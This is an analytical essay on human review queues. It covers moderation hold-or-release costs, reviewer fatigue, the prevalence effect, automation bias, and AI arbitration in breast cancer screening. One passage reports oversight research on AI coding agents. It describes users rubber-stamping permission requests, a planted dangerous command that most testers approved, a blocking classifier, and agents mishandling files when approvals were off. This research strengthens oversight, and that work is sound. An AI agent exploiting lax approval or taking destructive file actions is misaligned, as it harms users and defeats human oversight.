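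*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study comparing AI support with standard care for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. With AI, the stroke team was notified 22 minutes sooner, and the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure on the artery was 23 minutes shorter. Earlier treatment is stronger evidence of benefit than a faster report. In another hospital study, the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. The initial median of more than eight hours suggests that many of these scans had been waiting in a routine queue, so a department that already reads scans quickly should expect a smaller gain.

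Reordering scans does not add reading time, so moving some up pushes others back. For one radiologist at 90% load, the mean wait is nine times the mean reading time. If AI moves a tenth of the scans to the front, their mean wait falls to about one reading time, while the mean wait for the rest rises to 9.9. The average over all scans is still nine. This is worthwhile if the AI picks the right scans, but an urgent scan that it misses waits longer than it would have without AI.

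### What happens to a case while it waits

A platform can hold a disputed post until someone reviews it, or release it and remove it later if necessary. If harm and inconvenience are spread evenly over 24 hours, releasing the average disputed post costs 12.6 cents per hour of waiting, and holding it costs 20.2 cents. Release is the better default here because about 97% of disputed posts are harmless. Holding a post becomes cheaper when its chance of being harmful exceeds 4.8%, which is also the threshold for automatic removal.

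The choice between holding and releasing posts that await review matters more when the backlog is large. After 30 days of higher volume with 33 reviewers, a platform that holds posts would be withholding about 17,300 harmless ones, while a platform that releases them would be displaying about 540 harmful ones. Hostile users who know the default can also exploit it by filling the queue.

A compromise is to limit a post's reach, for example by showing it to the author's followers but not recommending it to anyone else. If showing a post to half its audience does half the harm and causes half the inconvenience, the cost is midway between the costs of releasing and holding it, so one of those two is always at least as cheap. Limiting reach is the best choice only if the share of harm it prevents is much larger than the share of inconvenience it causes. If it prevented 80% of the harm at 30% of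 the cost of a full removal, it would cost 8.6 cents an hour, less than either alternative. This seems plausible for posts that do most of their damage by spreading to strangers.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, is more cautious. It requires the operator to state how long an action remains reversible and to refuse the action if reviewers can't answer within that time. This makes sense for many payments. If a $1,000 transfer has a 3% chance of being fraudulent and the money can't be recovered, releasing it costs $30 on average, while refusing it costs $4.85 if inconveniencing an honest customer costs $5. The same rule would cost more than it saved if applied to the average disputed post.

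A patient whose scan is on a worklist goes without a diagnosis until someone reads it, so the hospital has no equivalent of choosing between hold and release. It can shorten the wait only by reordering the list or adding radiologists.

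## How reviewers perform under load

The staffing figures for the running example assume that reviewers are right 95% of the time, regardless of how many posts they open or how few are harmful. But reviewers may tire over a shift, miss harmful cases because they are rare, dismiss alarms out of habit, or defer to a model's answer. Rest is an obvious remedy only for the first of these problems, though people often call all of them fatigue.

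### Why accuracy is a poor measure

In the running example, a reviewer who clears every disputed post is 97% accurate but worse than having no reviewer. Each post costs the platform $4.03 instead of $3.03, because the platform pays $1 for the review and still leaves the post up. This wastes $5,942 a day over the whole queue.

Some reviewers may want strong evidence before they remove a post. Suppose one of them can tell harmful posts from harmless ones as well as the reviewers in the example, but misses 30% of the harmful ones because of this caution. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this reviewer would wrongly remove only about 0.3% of the harmless ones.

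| Reviewers | Accuracy | Harmful posts caught (of 180) | Harmless posts removed | Cost per disputed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, posts stay up | 97.0% | 0 | 0 | $3.03 |
| Clear every post | 97.0% | 0 | 0 | $4.03 |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 95.0% | 171 | 288 | $1.39 |
| Equally skilled but reluctant to remove | 98.8% | 126 | 16 | $1.92 |

A team of reluctant reviewers would be the most accurate in the table, but it would cost the platform about $3,100 a day more than the least accurate team.

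### Decline over a shift

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts. Later researchers have attributed this decline to both mental overload and too little stimulation. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, recount this history and point out that almost all the evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms nobody.

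Their own study followed 360 specialists who read the mammograms of just over a million women in the English screening programme. During a run of 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours' work for most readers, the share of cancers they found did not measurably change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so they raised fewer false alarms, and their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases at the end of a session can't explain this, because in half of the data the two readers worked through each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same trend.

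The result doesn't rule out a modest decline in detection. If the trend were steady, the odds of finding a cancer would fall by about a fifth over 200 cases at the lower end of the study's 95% interval. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe, found that cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false recalls fell by 19%. Readers in both countries seem to have become more reluctant to recall women as they went on, like the reluctant reviewers in the table. Whether that does harm depends on how readily they recalled women at the start.

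These readers set their own pace, took breaks when they chose and knew that a miss could be fatal. A moderator working to a quota has less control and less at stake in each case. Although the study is good evidence that a decline in performance is avoidable, it is therefore only weak evidence that moderators avoid one.

### Missing what is rare

People who search for something rare miss it more often when it appears. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. They usually explain it by saying that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner.

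*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were on average 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller. Most rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, a range that includes the 3% in the running example.

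Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. If they are right, a reviewer could miss a harmful post early in a shift without being tired.

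Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the effect larger. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which presumably teaches people to expect nothing. An employer who scores each decision immediately could therefore make reviewers miss more.

Moderators seldom learn the right answer, however, which could push them the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. Deciding whether a comment is abusive is more like this task than like looking for a knife in a suitcase, so moderators who see few abusive comments might start removing mild ones. The visual-search evidence applies best to scans and images. For text, an operator would have to measure which way its reviewers drift.

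### Dismissing alarms out of habit

A reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms may stop examining new ones. Hospitals are the usual example. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, reports second-hand that physicians ignore 90% to 96% of alerts from clinical decision-support software. Besides coming from a vendor, this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Censinet also describes a system in which doctors had to review 109 alerts to find one patient who needed treatment. A doctor who dismissed 96% of those alerts would still act on about four for every such patient. Reviewers' dismissals can only be checked for mistakes if someone knows which alerts were true.

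AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, allow a better test because they ask for permission so often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth their attention.

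Anthropic then hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

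Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace manual approval with the classifier. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people, and some may have reached 50 requests because they were clicking quickly from the start. But even the early rate is very low, so long sessions can't be the main reason the testers missed the command.

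Surveys suggest that people know they are not reading everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more requests, but awareness of the risk was not enough to make people careful.

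Careful reading sometimes does not help, because the request leaves out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned off approval requests or approved everything automatically. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A moderator who sees a disputed comment without the surrounding conversation has a similar problem.

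### Deferring to the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it on 48 physicians, 18 of them students in their final year. The participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last.

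The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's answer, and those first answers did not get significantly worse, so the bad advice was worsening judgments that people could make without it. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. In the first block, when the AI was still working well, participants using it did worse than the AI alone.

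The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. The mismatch may have confused people as well as warning them. A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. But the decline began before the last block, and participants did worse with a less reliable AI than they had without help.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates the effect of a machine's answer from the effect of knowing that a machine gave it. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair score, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. Some teachers learned that the score came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI.

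When the score was too harsh, teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of about 1.4 points if the score was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The label's effect was also small compared with the error that remained under the colleague label. The original score was wrong by three points, and teachers who saw that label still missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Seeing any earlier answer may matter more than who gave it, although the experiment had no group that graded the work without seeing a score.

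Radiologists reacted to the source in the opposite way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four second readers saw the marks that a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had made on mammograms from 220 women. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who the first reader was and 13.6% when they did not. Their odds of correcting an error were about twice as high when the AI had made it as when a human had. But their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

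Reviewers' knowledge of the AI may explain part of the difference. The radiologists had read a summary of its common mistakes and practised on ten cases, while the physicians in the heart-sound trial had heard mainly about its high accuracy. A warning about particular mistakes gives a reviewer something to look for. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, which would make any reader more alert.

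Reviewers working through a queue of disagreements are likely to defer to the AI less than participants did in either experiment, because they see two conflicting answers. They lose that protection if the screen presents one model's answer as the recommendation.

### What the work costs reviewers

A review price based on wages leaves out harm to the people who do the work. Moderators who look at violence and abuse every day can suffer lasting psychological injury. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered roughly 11,000 people and averaged less than $5,000 each before legal fees.

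The choice of queue affects how much harmful material each reviewer sees. In the running example, a reviewer opens about 180 posts a day. Five or six are harmful if the queue contains disagreements between the models, about 42 if it contains everything that one model flags, and about 162 if it contains posts that both models flag. The disagreement queue is therefore milder, but harmful posts are easier to miss in it. Raising the alarm precision makes reviewers more likely to expect harm and also exposes them to more of it.

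Staff turnover adds a cost that is easier to estimate. Suppose 20 of the platform's 39 reviewers leave each year and each replacement spends 30 paid days in training. At $180 a day, training costs $108,000 a year, or about 5 cents per review. If new reviewers are then right only 85% of the time for their first three months, their extra mistakes add another 10 cents per review, averaged over the whole queue, which is twice the cost of training.

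Vacancies also increase the load on those who remain. Six unfilled posts reduce the team of 39 to 33, which leaves no slack. If overwork then drives more people to leave, the load on the rest grows again. Meta employees' accounts of "skeleton teams" suggest this is a practical concern, although they don't show how many people left because of the work and how many the company let go.

### Breaks, quotas and planted cases

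Compulsory breaks have generally not helped people catch more targets. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time found the same share of simulated threats as screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes with the option to stop. Mammography readers recalled more women after a break but found no more cancers, so most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should be free to work uninterrupted for as long as they choose. Breaks also give moderators relief from distressing material, and these findings are not a reason to withhold them.

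Changing the order of cases also failed to help. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the trial that supplied the English data, explains why it was tried. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, they may miss the same cancers. Shared tiredness would therefore increase their error correlation and create silent errors. The trial reversed the order for one reader, but this had no effect, as one would expect if detection was not declining.

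None of these studies tested a quota for moderators. A quota that allowed more time per case might not remove the prevalence effect, because the effect persisted in the laboratory when people had to wait before answering. The permission experiment gives some support for limiting how many requests a person faces in one session, but a limit alone would achieve little, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

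Planted test cases have better support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets among the ordinary trials instead. Their 102 student participants looked for a letter T among Ls. The test condition added 50 trials with feedback to 250 real trials, a tenth of which had a target. The students found more of the real targets without an increase in false alarms, whether the extra trials came in one burst or were spread out.

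Further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. The planted targets seemed to work by making targets appear more common and drawing people's eyes to similar features. A platform that planted only obvious threats would therefore do little to help reviewers notice coded language. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

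Planting harmful posts is an expensive remedy if it depends on making harm seem common. In Becker and colleagues' scattered condition, targets appeared in a quarter of all trials. To match that, the platform in the running example would have to plant about 1,740 harmful posts a day. At $1 each, they would cost about $1,740 a day, so they would save money only if they recovered more than half of the $3,100 a day that reluctant reviewers cost. The platform would also need about 50 reviewers instead of 39, and each would see around 45 harmful posts a day instead of five or six.

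Measuring performance with planted cases is much cheaper. If each of the 39 reviewers judged 50 planted harmful posts over a month, a careful reviewer would catch 47 or 48 and a reluctant one about 35. This would cost $1,950 a month and barely change how common harmful posts seemed to reviewers. The planted posts would have to be as difficult as the disputed ones, or the test would overstate everyone's performance.

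Reward may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the prevalence effect in a laboratory task. A platform that paid reviewers only for catching harmful posts would give them a reason to remove harmless ones, so any bonus would also have to penalise wrongful removals.

### Hiding the models' answers and choosing the reviewer

A common recommendation is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's answer, but this failed in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The mismatched pictures may explain part of that gap, but answering first had no overall benefit either. Participants became less confident in their first answers even though those answers stayed about as good, so when the AI disagreed, they seem to have doubted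 their own answers more than the AI's.

The same trial gives more support to hiding the answer altogether, because only the assisted judgments got worse. Reviewers would also lose little information in the running example. The two models are equally accurate, so knowing which one flagged a post doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the post is harmful. If one model were much better than the other, hiding its answer would withhold useful evidence. The studies conflict on hiding only the source. It would have helped the teachers with harsh scores, but the second readers corrected fewer errors when they did not know the source.

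To choose reviewers by skill, an operator has to test them. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a 2026 study led by David Dobolyi that gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgments with those of six algorithms. People varied widely in ability, and the algorithms generally agreed most with the highest scorers. The study did not test how many of the algorithms' errors people would correct, but it suggests that an operator should not treat frequent agreement with a model as a sign of laziness. A reviewer may agree because they defer to the model or because both are right, and the operator can tell which only by using cases with known answers.

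In the running example, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time saves the platform 79 cents more per post than one who is right 85% of the time, or about $142 over a day's work. Matching cases to reviewers' skills usually cut costs in the simulations by Alves and colleagues, but it can lengthen waits. Splitting ten reviewers at 90% load into two specialist queues of five would lengthen the average wait from about 1 minute 20 seconds to 3 minutes. The extra delay costs less than half a cent per disputed post on average, while each percentage point of accuracy is worth about 8 cents.

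## Breast screening when a radiologist and an AI disagree

Breast screening offers the best evidence on disagreement queues because many of the errors that both readers make are eventually discovered. A platform may never learn that two models wrongly left up a post, but a cancer that two readers miss may cause symptoms before the woman's next appointment (an interval cancer) or be found at her next screening (a next-round cancer). A study that follows women for long enough can therefore check the cases on which everyone agreed as well as those that went to arbitration.

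### Double reading before and after AI

The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two specialists read each mammogram, although few of the women have cancer. In Norway, which also uses double reading, screening found cancer in 0.63% of the women screened in 2024. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, cite evidence that a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%. Without arbitration, a programme would have to recall every woman flagged by either reader or ignore the cancers that only one reader saw.

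Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing the second reader with an AI. They ran Mia, a program from the British company Kheiron, on 275,900 past screening cases from Britain and Hungary, and paired its results with the original first readers' decisions. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. At the British sites, Mia flagged 10% to 11% of healthy women, while first readers flagged 3% to 5%.

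No one arbitrated the new disagreements. The simulation used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. Whenever the two human readers had agreed and Mia had not, the simulated panel sided with the humans. Mia flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 counted as detected. The method therefore largely guaranteed the study's finding that accuracy would barely change, and it could not show whether a real panel would have accepted more of Mia's flags.

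The AI's higher rate of false flags seems a better explanation for the longer queue than any tendency of second human readers to agree with the first reader's decision, which they can often see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British services, three of which arbitrated only disagreements. Of those three, the one that hid the first decision arbitrated 3.4% of cases, and the two that showed it arbitrated 2.7% and 3.9%. This is only a rough check, because three services are too few to settle the matter.

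### Real readers arbitrate the disagreements

Warren and colleagues replaced the simulated panel with real readers. They used mammograms taken mostly in 2016 from 50,000 women at two London centres, and followed the women's records for 39 months. After excluding women whose images the Google system couldn't process and a few with incomplete records, they analysed 45,602. The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the second arbitrates every case that either reader would recall.

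Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, with 3 to 36 years' experience, worked in pairs on 8,732 arbitrations. Some were disagreements between the two original readers, and others were between the first reader and the AI. The pairs looked at the current and previous mammograms before seeing the earlier opinions. In AI cases they also saw boxes around suspicious areas, but no confidence score. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, so the others relied on a ten-minute video, 100 training cases and a short pilot.

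| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women sent to arbitration, first centre | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Women sent to arbitration, second centre | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Cancers flagged before arbitration (of 723) | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Healthy women flagged before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

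Both arrangements seem to miss about half of the 723 cancers because that total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The share of cancers recalled was 1.2 percentage points higher with AI (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2). Final accuracy was therefore about the same, but readers had to arbitrate many more cases with AI.

The arbitration rate rose much less at the second centre, mainly because that centre already arbitrated many cases. Its human readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women between them, compared with 6.4% at the first centre. They may have flagged more because they knew a panel would check every recall. Replacing one of them with an AI that flags many healthy women therefore adds less to the arbitration queue than it does at the first centre.

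Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage. The human reader and AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers, but after arbitration the difference was nine. Kelly and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with AI raises cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that a programme should not expect to keep most of that gain.

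### The cancers that readers overruled

The readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The readers also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

That ratio overstates how well arbitration worked for cancers that appeared later. The AI flagged about 105 of these, and the readers overruled 80, or 76%, compared with 74% of its flags on healthy women. They overruled only about 4% of its flags on cancers that the original screening had found. The readers could recognise the more visible cancers, but they barely distinguished women who would later be diagnosed from women who would stay healthy.

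Some of the AI's 105 correct flags were probably due to chance. It flagged 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers. Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had drawn its boxes for 84 of the 93 women whose flags the readers overruled. In 24 cases, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. In 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly, so the flag was right about the woman but gave the readers a poor reason to recall her. It would therefore be unfair to count all 93 as careless dismissals.

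Previous mammograms seem to explain many of the overruled flags. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all women in the AI arbitrations. The readers could use those images to see that a suspicious area had not changed in years, but the AI could not. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. Among women who had attended before, the AI had the higher recall rate. A programme could therefore start by using AI as the second reader for first visits, although these made up only 14% of screenings.

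### How much reading time the AI saves

Warren and colleagues report that AI reduced reading time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming an arbitration takes as much reader time as five single readings. Their own counts of readings and arbitrations give smaller savings.

At the first centre, the AI replaced 23,019 of 46,038 readings but raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. The 1,267 extra arbitrations were equivalent to 6,335 readings, leaving a net saving of 16,684. Dividing this by the original 46,038 readings gives the published saving of 36%. But that total leaves out the 891 arbitrations that two human readers would also have needed, equivalent to another 4,455 readings. Including them in the original workload lowers the saving to 33%. The same correction reduces the second centre's published saving from 44% to 34%.

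Both pairs of figures also omit the women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process, who would still need two human readers. If arbitration rates for these women stayed the same, the saving across all women would be about 31%. Kelly and colleagues include both existing arbitrations and unprocessed cases, and find a saving of 32% across five services.

The result depends heavily on how long an arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues counted an arbitration as five readings, a ratio they took from a 2005 study. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) cites Norwegian measurements that suggest a higher ratio. A reading took 41 seconds on average and a consensus discussion took 2 minutes 12 seconds. With two or three radiologists in the discussion, it uses as much radiologist time as about eight readings. The paper's own calculation rounds the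 times up, which makes an arbitration equal to 12.5 readings.

| Cost of one arbitration | Saving at first centre | Saving at second centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 33% | 34% |
| 8 readings | 24% | 27% |
| 12.5 readings | 13% | 20% |
| 18 readings | about 0% | 14% |

The saving disappears when an arbitration costs as much as 18 single readings at the first centre, or 40 at the second. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, it would disappear at only 11. Replacing the second reader could save very little at a centre that now arbitrates few cases and holds long panel discussions.

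The staff who save reading time may not be the ones who do the extra work. Kelly and colleagues point out that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate them. In those services, the AI would free radiographers' time but give radiologists more to do.

### Recalls can cost more than readings

Screen reading is a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues estimate that it took 6.5 work-years in Norway in 2024, or about 9% of radiologists' working time at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 work-years, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total time.

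Assessing recalled women took another 6.2 work-years, because each recall needs about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessment would take 10.8 work-years, and the extra 4.6 would be more than the AI would save. On the same assumptions, a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel the saving. If consensus discussions also rose from 7.2% of cases to 10%, the break-even recall rate would fall to about 4.3%.

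Hovda and colleagues tested the 5.5% rate as a scenario, not a forecast. Recalls did not rise in Warren and colleagues' study, and at the first centre they fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. But a one-hour assessment takes as long as 60 one-minute readings, so the workload depends heavily on how many of the AI's flags the panel accepts. A panel that accepted more of them might find more early cancers but leave radiologists with more work than before.

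### Reviewing only the AI's extra flags

A screening programme can keep its two human readers and add AI to look for cancers they missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study that tested this on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the answer from the AI, Mia. If they decided not to recall a woman but Mia flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram.

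Mia raised 1,345 of these extra alarms, about one for every eight women. The senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that normal screening had found. Seven of the 11 were invasive. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where a third reader cleared them before the AI flagged them again.

Extra alarms had a precision of only 0.8%, but 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. The average was about 32 seconds, using the midpoint of each recorded time band. With two or three people present, a review took little more staff time than the 59 seconds that de Vries and colleagues cite for an ordinary reading. Reviewing all the extra alarms took roughly 24 to 35 hours of staff time. At the Norwegian rate of one hour per recall, the 55 recalls would have added 55 hours, bringing the total to seven or eight hours of specialists' time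 per additional cancer detected.

The short reviews may still have been careful. In more than half of the dismissals, the readers saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, and in another 30% the marked area looked benign. Three of the 11 cancers were found through reviews of 30 seconds or less. But the number of cancers among the 1,290 women whose alarms the readers dismissed is still unknown, because three-year follow-up results are not yet available.

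With the AI, the Aberdeen panel found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a larger gain than in Warren and colleagues' London study. There, the AI arrangement recalled only ten more interval and next-round cancers than two human readers did, or about 0.2 per 1,000. The programs and populations differed, and Aberdeen kept its second reader. The instructions may have mattered too, since de Vries and colleagues told the panel to recall women with subtle changes that might be cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious ones.

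A stricter operating point would have made the queue more efficient. De Vries and colleagues calculated that it would have detected 10 of the 11 cancers with 896 alarms and 45 recalls. The other 449 alarms, a third of the total, led to ten recalls and the detection of one cancer, compared with an average of one cancer per 122 alarms overall. Whether detecting that cancer justifies the extra work is a clinical judgment.

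The extra review can't save time by itself, so de Vries and colleagues combined it with a simulated rule that drops the second human reader when the first reader and Mia agree not to recall. The combined system would cut human readings by 31% if one person reviews each extra alarm, 25% if two do, and 19% if three do. The live panel had two or three reviewers, so the lower figures are the better guide. However, these figures count every reading equally, and the extra reviews were mostly short.

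### Letting the AI choose who gets a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial used the AI's risk score, rather than disagreement between the AI and a reader, to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. This avoids a long queue of disputes, but makes screening more dependent on how well one person judges the AI's marks, including how well they resist automation bias.

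MASAI is also the strongest test of any of these designs, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that reading workload fell by 44%. An interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion* found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. By the Norwegian calculation, that increase would use up about 0.4 of the 3.3 work-years saved by removing one reader.

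The trial's main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target of ruling out a 20% increase but did not show a reduction.

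Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so detecting more cancers raises it even if there are just as many interval cancers, which are diagnosed after symptoms appear between screenings. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the additional detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

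Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would be stronger evidence that the AI had led to earlier diagnoses.

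Results from routine use are consistent with this. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth and reading workload by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with almost the same recall rate. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

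### Comparing the three designs

| Design | Main evidence | Human reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader, and a panel arbitrates disagreements | Warren and colleagues: real arbitration of past mammograms | 33% to 34% less time, at five readings per arbitration | No significant change |
| Two people read, and a panel reviews the AI's extra flags | GEMINI: live use | 6% more readings for each panel member | 11 more, on top of 106 |
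| AI's score determines who gets a second reader | MASAI: randomised trial | 44% fewer readings | 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.0 |

The studies used different AI systems and measured workload differently, so the designs in the table can't be ranked precisely. Even so, the MASAI design has the best evidence for programmes that mainly want to save readers' time. Reviewing only the extra flags makes more sense for a programme that wants to find more cancers and has senior readers to spare. Arbitrating every disagreement creates a longer queue, and the panel in Warren and colleagues' study rejected most of the early detections that might have justified the wait.

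The first design has done somewhat better in live use. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which de Vries and colleagues summarise, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that both radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and that a high AI score could send a case to the consensus panel even if neither radiologist had flagged it. ScreenTrustCAD therefore tested how the panel responded to AI flags, but not how a radiologist would read a mammogram knowing that no second radiologist would read it.

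### What past mammograms can't show

The first readers in Warren and colleagues' study made their decisions years earlier, when they expected a human colleague to read the same images. A reader paired with an AI might become more cautious or more relaxed, which would change how often the two disagree and which errors they share. GEMINI's simulated savings have the same weakness, because they depend on readers performing just as well with a different workload and with AI as part of the routine.

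The London arbitrators also knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's care. Even when they arbitrated between the two original human readers, they failed to recall 26 of the 352 cancers that the clinics had found. The same people arbitrated both arrangements, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how they would act with a patient waiting. When they recalled a woman whose cancer was found later, the study counted it as a detection, although further tests at the time might have found nothing.

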